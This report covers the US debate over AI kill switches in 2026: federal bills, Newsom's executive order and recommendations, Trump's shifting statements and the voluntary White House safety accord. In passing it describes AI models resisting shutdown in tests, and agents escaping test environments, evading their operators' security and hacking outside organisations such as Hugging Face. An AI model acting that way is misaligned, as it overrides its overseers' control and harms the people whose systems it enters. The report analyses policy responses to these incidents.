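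### The other bills in Congress

Of the other federal bills on advanced AI in 2026, only Lieu and Moran's would clearly let the government order a shutdown. Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, before the Hugging Face break-in. It would make developers report safety incidents involving their models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER AI Act covers audits, disclosure and incident reports. These last two bills would help officials learn of a problem but not let them stop it.

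The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to what Bartiromo asked about because it targets agents. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, sponsor the bill. Giella reported that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant or revoke their access. Revoking access is a kind of kill switch, and if an agent were loose in a company's network, it would probably be more useful than turning off the model behind the agent. But the institute's standards are usually voluntary, and the agent's owner would normally be the one to revoke access.

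Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, want to go much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. He announced the plan on 3 September, and the sponsors presented the bill on 23 September, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would ban systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was operating. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

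The ban would also cover systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Sanders would outlaw any system able to defeat the kind of switch Kennedy would require. This could cover more than superintelligence, since some existing models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how the regulator defined and tested for this ability. An agency enforcing the ban would presumably have some way to make a developer turn off a forbidden system, but the bill mainly aims to prevent anyone from building one.

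Kennedy's failed request was the closest any of these bills is known to have come to passing a chamber. In mid-September, Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's bill, or Hawley's AI safety bill. Two months later, Giella still saw little movement towards federal standards.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November 2026 and will take control when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. The majority party chairs the committees and largely decides which bills get a hearing or a vote, so a kill-switch bill should at least have a better chance of getting a hearing.

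Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called The Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that people had called this the "AI election" for a reason. His group's polling just before the vote found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who supported AI safety. The poll is weak evidence that AI decided many votes, because the group campaigns on the issue and it is easy for voters to tell a pollster that safety is good. It does suggest that supporting such a bill would carry little political risk.

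Democrats disagree with one another about what to pass. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that they generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that lawmakers in both parties were "all over the map". Sanders's ban and Trahan's audits, for example, reflect very different views on whether companies should build more powerful models at all.

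Trump can also veto a bill. Before the elections, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" and block legislation led by Democrats if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. A Democratic kill-switch bill would therefore need some Republican senators to pass, and far more Republicans in both chambers to survive a veto.

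The threat is also a problem for supporters who want to act before January. If Congress adjourns within ten days of passing a bill, not counting Sundays, the president can block it by leaving it unsigned, which is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override him.

Still, AI is one of the better tests of Trump's promise. Lieu's kill-switch bill in the House has a Republican co-sponsor, and Kennedy, who wrote the Senate bill, is a Republican. Trump could sign either without giving Democrats sole credit. Anyone trying to persuade him could cite his three-word remark from April, but it does not commit him to a particular bill. Kennedy's bill, which gives the government no switch, fits the remark as well as Lieu's does.

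### What Newsom's order did

Newsom's executive order did not need a legislature's approval, and some accounts gave the impression that it had created a kill switch. Townhall's headline was *Gavin Newsom Mandates AI 'Kill Switch' While Bashing Trump* (Charles, 2026). AFP's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026) and CNN's *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) were more accurate in using "explore" and "consider" rather than "mandates."

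The order required recommendations from state agencies and nothing from AI companies. As Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported, it gave the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to propose changes to state law. They had to advise on four things:

- how to require a kill switch
- how to require outside evaluation of models
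- how to have someone independent verify the safety plans that large developers must already publish
- how to extend incident reporting to cases in which a developer loses control of a model

Newsom's office confirmed this reading five days later. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), referred to a "potential" kill switch and listed an emergency shutoff among "proposals under consideration". But the office also promised that it was "advancing creation of" one, which helps explain the confusion. The digital rights group EFF read the order correctly and welcomed it as a way to start a much-needed dialogue (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026, *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*).

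More immediately, the order directed the Government Operations Agency to speed up its work on AI oversight laws that California had recently enacted, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). Earlier that month Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks. These organisations could one day supply the evidence for a shutdown, but SB 813 does not let them order one.

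### The bill he vetoed in 2024

Newsom had vetoed a kill-switch bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train, which meant stopping the training and operation of every copy they controlled.

His reasons had little to do with the switch. The R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* quotes him arguing that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also complained that SB 1047 would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the use was risky. He thought a law limited to the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

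After the veto, he asked a group of AI researchers for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he then signed SB 53, which does not require a shutdown capability.

By September 2026 he had much more of the evidence he had asked for. The preamble to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons. It also cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat the security measures of the companies running them. Supporters of a kill switch, who in 2024 had relied mostly on predictions, could now point to real incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face.

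New evidence does not resolve Newsom's other objection. His office said the new kill switch was for "frontier models", so it would probably also miss a small, specialised model, and would apply to a frontier model even if most of its uses were harmless. Newsom has changed his mind on this point without explaining why. The R Street Institute had already accused him of abandoning his own standard in a March 2026 order on what the state requires of AI companies that want to sell to it.

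Politics may also have influenced Newsom's September order. He is widely expected to run for president in 2028, and he presented the order as a response to Trump's inaction. A campaign would give him a motive to act quickly and publicly, but the timing also fits the incidents, which had alarmed many people who were not seeking office.

### A shutdown power for state officials

The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, went further than SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. They would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of an AI system they judged dangerous if the company responsible refused to contain it, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models but let them decide when to do so, though the state's attorney general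 could have sued violators. The recommendations would also require independent auditors to test models and would establish safety and security standards.

The state could use this power only after a company refused to act, which is a sensible limit that the House bill lacks. OpenAI chose on its own to switch off the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so California would have had nothing to order. But if Anthropic did refuse to withdraw Fable 5, as David Sacks claimed, state officials who shared Washington's fears could have ordered a shutdown without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

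That breadth is also the proposal's weakness, because a company can have good reasons to refuse, as Anthropic very probably did in June. A power that depends on officials "deeming" a system dangerous needs a definition of danger and a quick appeal. Without them, California will repeat the faults of the Commerce Department's letter.

The power is still only a proposal. Newsom has promoted the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation, and in September he raised the possibility of calling a special session. But he leaves office in early January 2027, so unless lawmakers act very quickly, his successor will decide whether to sign any bill they pass.

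### The federal effort to block state AI laws

Newsom's order gives the Trump administration almost nothing to attack because it asks state agencies for advice and places no burden on any developer. Newsom has been openly contemptuous of the federal campaign. The Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) warned that Trump's December 2025 order threatened state laws on frontier models, child safety and sexual deepfakes. Newsom issued his order on state purchasing in March 2026, days after the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. The law firm Akin Gump observed in *Executive Order N-5-26* that both sides had so far acted mainly through executive orders and recommendations to legislators. Both sides were still dealing with the kill switch largely in this way in November.

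A California statute based on the recommendations would be a much better target. It would regulate how companies develop and run frontier models, which the White House wants Congress to forbid states from doing. It would also be more open to the argument that states may not regulate business beyond their borders. The pork law that the Supreme Court upheld restricted only sales in California, whereas a California order to shut a model down completely would also cut off customers in Texas and France.

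The state could avoid this by ordering the developer to cut off only users in California. Companies already restrict online services by location, and doing so would be far easier than checking every user's nationality, as Anthropic would have had to do in June. But a model that was attacking banks could continue from servers in another state, so an order narrow enough to survive a court challenge might not stop the danger that justified it.

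Congress could settle the question by passing a law that overrides state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced, would have conflicted with California's plan for mandatory audits. It did not cover the shutdown power, so it might not have conflicted with that. Trahan's proposed revision would probably remove the conflict over audits. The new Democratic majorities make a broad ban on state AI laws less likely, especially one without strong federal rules in exchange. Even a Republican Senate rejected such a ban almost unanimously.

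## Trump's September 2026 statements and the White House accord

In mid-September 2026, Trump was arguing that AI needed no new safeguards, while John Kennedy and Gavin Newsom were calling for AI kill switches. But on 29 September he signed a safety agreement with six technology companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and called it "a form of protection". The accord is voluntary, and published accounts of its terms describe no requirement that companies be able to shut a model down.

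### From "something to stop them" to a "hoax"

In early September, Trump said about AI that we "always have something to stop them". Answering Bartiromo in April, he had agreed that a kill switch should exist, but now he was confident that some way of stopping AI already did. "Something" could mean an off-switch, an export-control letter or unplugging the machines. He was right about models that run only on machines their developers and cloud partners control, as the June shutdown of Fable 5 had shown, but wrong about open-weight models. Having a way to stop a model also doesn't help if nobody uses it, as OpenAI found in July.

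Trump's tone hardened after Saturday 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Amodei's reasons were AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and of doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also asked the government to help with international coordination.

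This was awkward for Trump, who had argued since January 2025 that rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Now the heads of two leading companies were saying they should slow down.

*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that Trump first answered on Sunday 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, by blaming "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen. Early the next morning, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reported that he expected AI to bring "more good than bad". He had told Bartiromo much the same in April.

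Later that Monday he went much further in a series of social media posts. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", and suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. He said that the one control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America already had one.

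If Trump meant "all other things bad" literally, he was withdrawing two earlier statements in his September post. In April, he had granted that AI could probably undermine confidence in the banking system, and in June he had said that Anthropic might have been a national security threat a week earlier. He may only have meant to dismiss the idea of machines taking over.

Trump made one real argument in his posts, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He seems to have thought this made the executives look foolish, but it is more a reason to believe them. A company has less to gain from exaggerating the dangers of its own product if it is also asking for rules that would cost it money. Critics of big AI companies often suspect that they want regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors more. That would be a reasonable ground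 for suspicion, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that regulation would ruin the companies asking for it.

Trump did have one prominent ally in the industry, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the same Monday, Trump phoned Huang while Huang was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang had long called the risks overblown. His company also sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer if they slowed down.

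### The president as the guardrail

Although Trump called fears about AI a hoax that day, he also claimed in the same posts that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He may have meant the June export controls, the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, or both.

The two claims can be compatible. Trump may have believed that AI itself was no threat, that a few companies might misbehave, and that a capable president could deal with them one at a time and so would serve as the kill switch. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he also said the industry was already regulated, which would make a new law unnecessary.

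The attack on Hugging Face shows what is wrong with relying on a president. OpenAI took nine days to realise that the agents in Hugging Face's servers were its own, and until then no president, however clever, could have known which company to order to stop them. A president also needs legal authority, which was doubtful even for Lutnick's letter in June. If the safeguard is Trump's intelligence, it lasts only until he leaves office in January 2029.

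None of the posts quoted in that day's reports uses the phrase "kill switch", but they help explain what happened to Kennedy's bill two days later. Kennedy feared that people would lose control of AI, and the leader of his party had just called that sort of fear a hoax. Republican senators without strong views of their own had little reason to side with him.

### The "globalist scheme"

At the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI and said that the United States would press ahead with superintelligence, according to *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026). Superintelligence normally means AI that far surpasses human intelligence, but Trump was starting to use the term for AI in general.

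"Globalist" is Trump's usual word for people who want international bodies to limit what nations do. At the UN he was therefore objecting partly to limits on AI and partly to foreigners setting them. The speech does not strictly contradict what he told Bartiromo, because an American law requiring American companies to install an off-switch would not be globalist. But the speech does leave less room for the international coordination that Altman had asked for ten days earlier.

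About a week later, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though a summit with President Xi Jinping had made progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This is the weakest point in his reasoning, because he opposed safeguards on the grounds that they might let China overtake America, and an agreement under which both countries slowed down or adopted the same safeguards would address that concern. He has some grounds for doubting that such an agreement would work, since neither country could easily check what the other was running in its data centres. But that is a reason to negotiate over inspections, and without any agreement the race with China will always be a reason not to act.

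### What the companies promised

A week after the UN speech, on Tuesday 29 September, Trump met at the White House with the leaders of the companies he had been criticising. They signed a one-page accord, with a second page for signatures, which Trump published on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the clearest account of its terms. The signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Altman was giving the keynote speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

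Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
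2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless.

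The accord's structure resembles the way large companies oversee their finances. Managers keep the accounts under a system of controls, internal auditors check the system, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. The model is sensible because each layer can catch what the one below it missed. In finance, however, the law supports every layer, while the accord's layers have no such legal backing. American law requires public companies to have an independent audit committee, accounting standards define what the auditor must check, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Congress added the committee requirement and those prison terms in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose outside auditor had approved misleading accounts for years.

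Half of the companies that signed had recently failed to do what they were now promising about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

### Could the accord stop a model?

Mascellino's account of the accord includes no promise to build or maintain a shutdown mechanism, no event that would require a company to use one, and no role for the government in ordering a shutdown. The closest provision is the repeated duty to fix problems. Turning a model off is sometimes the only adequate fix, but a company could instead retrain the model, add a filter, or decide that the problem was not serious.

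The accord could still have helped in July. OpenAI was not running its best monitors on the tests from which its agents escaped, and the internal team in the second layer would be responsible for noticing such a gap. The board committee might also have helped. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations. A safety team that reports to independent directors can take such warnings to them when executives will not listen, and the directors would then have had months to act.

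The accord would have done much less about Fable 5 in June. Anthropic knew about Amazon's jailbreak and had concluded that it was minor. That decision could have stood even if all four layers had worked perfectly, because the accord does not let anyone overrule a company that has considered a risk and accepted it. Anthropic was very probably right that time, but a company that was wrong could not be overruled either.

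The board committee's independence will also vary by company. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so a committee that wanted to switch off Meta's best model against his wishes would not last long.

Open-weight models are another gap. Meta and Nvidia have both released them and cannot monitor other people's copies, so the first layer can work for these models only before release.

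### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", in effect acknowledging that it is not legally binding. It created no new regulatory requirements, and he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. "It's almost like a constitution in a way," he said, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). The comparison is poor because a constitution gives courts and officials powers to use against people who break it, while the published accounts of the accord describe no penalty for a company that ignores it.

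A company that broke its promise could still face consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers, which might include a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. Investors could sue if a company had falsely told them it was complying. This matters for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and whose leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The administration might also be harder on a company that had embarrassed the president by breaking an agreement he had signed, and after June every developer knew that the Commerce Department could send a letter.

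That last possibility is probably a company's strongest reason to comply, but also the least satisfactory, because it depends on whether officials notice a violation and whether they like the company. Officials might treat two companies very differently for doing the same thing.

Those who welcomed the accord disagreed about what it was. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote as if the matter were settled, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu thought Washington had formally chosen industry self-regulation as its response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also referred to self-regulation in its headline.

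Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord left companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is probably the accord's central weakness. An auditor can only check whether a company meets a standard, so a company that writes its own standard can pass the audit by promising very little.

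### "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of a new era. Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

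The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. An agency that had to protect people from a faulty benefits algorithm on 28 September still had that duty on 30 September, under a new name. The order does not affect whether anyone can shut a model down.

The government's new vocabulary makes the debate harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a technology that is still hypothetical, which Bernie Sanders's bill would ban. The government's "super intelligence" includes even spam filters. In their accord, Trump and six companies agreed on how to supervise the frontier models that companies are training and selling now. Someone who hears that the accord is about super intelligence could easily believe that they agreed on how to control machines smarter than humans.

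The name is also an odd choice because Trump had called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax in his posts of 14 September. Fears of a takeover are mostly about superintelligence, and within about two weeks he had adopted that word as the name for all AI.

### The task force and the deadlines

By 4 October, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Bessent had called the April meeting with the banks and received Amazon's warning in June, so he already knew about some of the risks. Clayton's appointment continued a shift of work from the Commerce Department to intelligence and security officials, which had begun with the June testing order.

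On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. Reuters reported that all six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and attributed the auditor deadline to Trump's AI task force. It listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX has owned since February. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

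These deadlines make the accord more substantial than it looked in September. It is almost impossible to break a promise that has no date, but on 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. Minimum standards would also partly address Wheeler's criticism, because a company could no longer pass its audit by setting itself an easy test.

The auditors, however, are due a month before the standards they will presumably use, so at first they can do little more than study each company's existing controls. Companies had only four weeks from the announcement to hire them, over the Christmas holidays, and few firms know how to audit a frontier model. Some companies may give a new title to an evaluator they already work with. That would meet the deadline, and might even be the best choice, but it would add little scrutiny.

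The January standards are the most likely place for a shutdown requirement to enter the accord. A standard for internal controls could require companies to be able to stop any model within a fixed time, to practise doing so, and to give a named person the authority to decide. OpenAI's half-hour limit for explaining a serious alert would be a reasonable starting point. Companies could comply easily, since they can already turn off models that they run themselves. The rule would also fit Trump's April remark without giving the government a new power. The administration has not mentioned such a requirement in its announced plans for the standards.

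### Did Trump change his mind?

Trump appears to have reversed his position repeatedly between April and December. He agreed that there should be a kill switch, then dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, and two weeks later signed a safety accord.

Pressure is one explanation for the last step. In the two weeks before the signing, Kennedy had tried to pass a bill, Newsom had issued an order, Sanders had presented his ban, and the companies' leaders were asking for oversight. Congressional elections were weeks away, and polls showed large majorities in favour of AI safeguards. On 14 September, Trump said that a smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. By 29 September, he was praising a document that called for outside auditors and independent directors, and he said that it offered protection.

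But if Trump gave way, he conceded very little. The accord committed him to nothing and restricted only the companies that chose to follow it. On the morning he signed it, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He rejected cooperation with China at about the same time. If he had come to believe Amodei's warnings, he would probably have asked for more than a one-page accord. The pressure explains the accord's existence and timing better than any change in his beliefs does.

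Another explanation, which accounts for most of what he signed, is that he had wanted companies to police themselves all along. His administration's March proposals to Congress favoured industry-led standards, the testing in the June order was voluntary, and at the signing he praised "tremendous self-policing". His answer to Bartiromo is also consistent with this, since he did not say that the government should control the switch.

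A commitment to self-policing does not explain why Trump's officials forced Fable offline instead of letting Anthropic decide whether it was safe. Three months later, Trump boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. He seems to object less to government power over AI companies than to rules that fix in advance how the government must use it. Neither voluntary agreements nor sudden orders bind the president. A statute like Lieu and Moran's would give his officials more power to shut models down, but it would also specify when they could use that power and let companies challenge them in court.

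Trump's statements may also be a poor guide to his administration's policy in general. He called the fears a hoax on 14 September, but the testing order he had signed because of such dangers stayed in force. He had called off the signing of a similar order at the last moment in May, then signed this one in June. In the April interview, he gave two conflicting answers about the banks.

Some of his comments matched his administration's actions, though. He began talking about superintelligence at the UN on 22 September and made it the government's official term a week later. He repeatedly said he would not let regulation slow American companies, and the accord imposed none.

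Trump's statements about the danger of AI changed the most. In 2024 he called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing there was, in April 2026 something to be careful with, and by September a hoax. His view of regulation hardly changed over the same period. On the evidence so far, a preference for acting without fixed rules explains his decisions better than a change of mind does, and his remarks about danger depend heavily on who has just been speaking. In April that was an interviewer worried about banks, and in September it was Amodei, whom many of Trump's supporters already regarded as an enemy.
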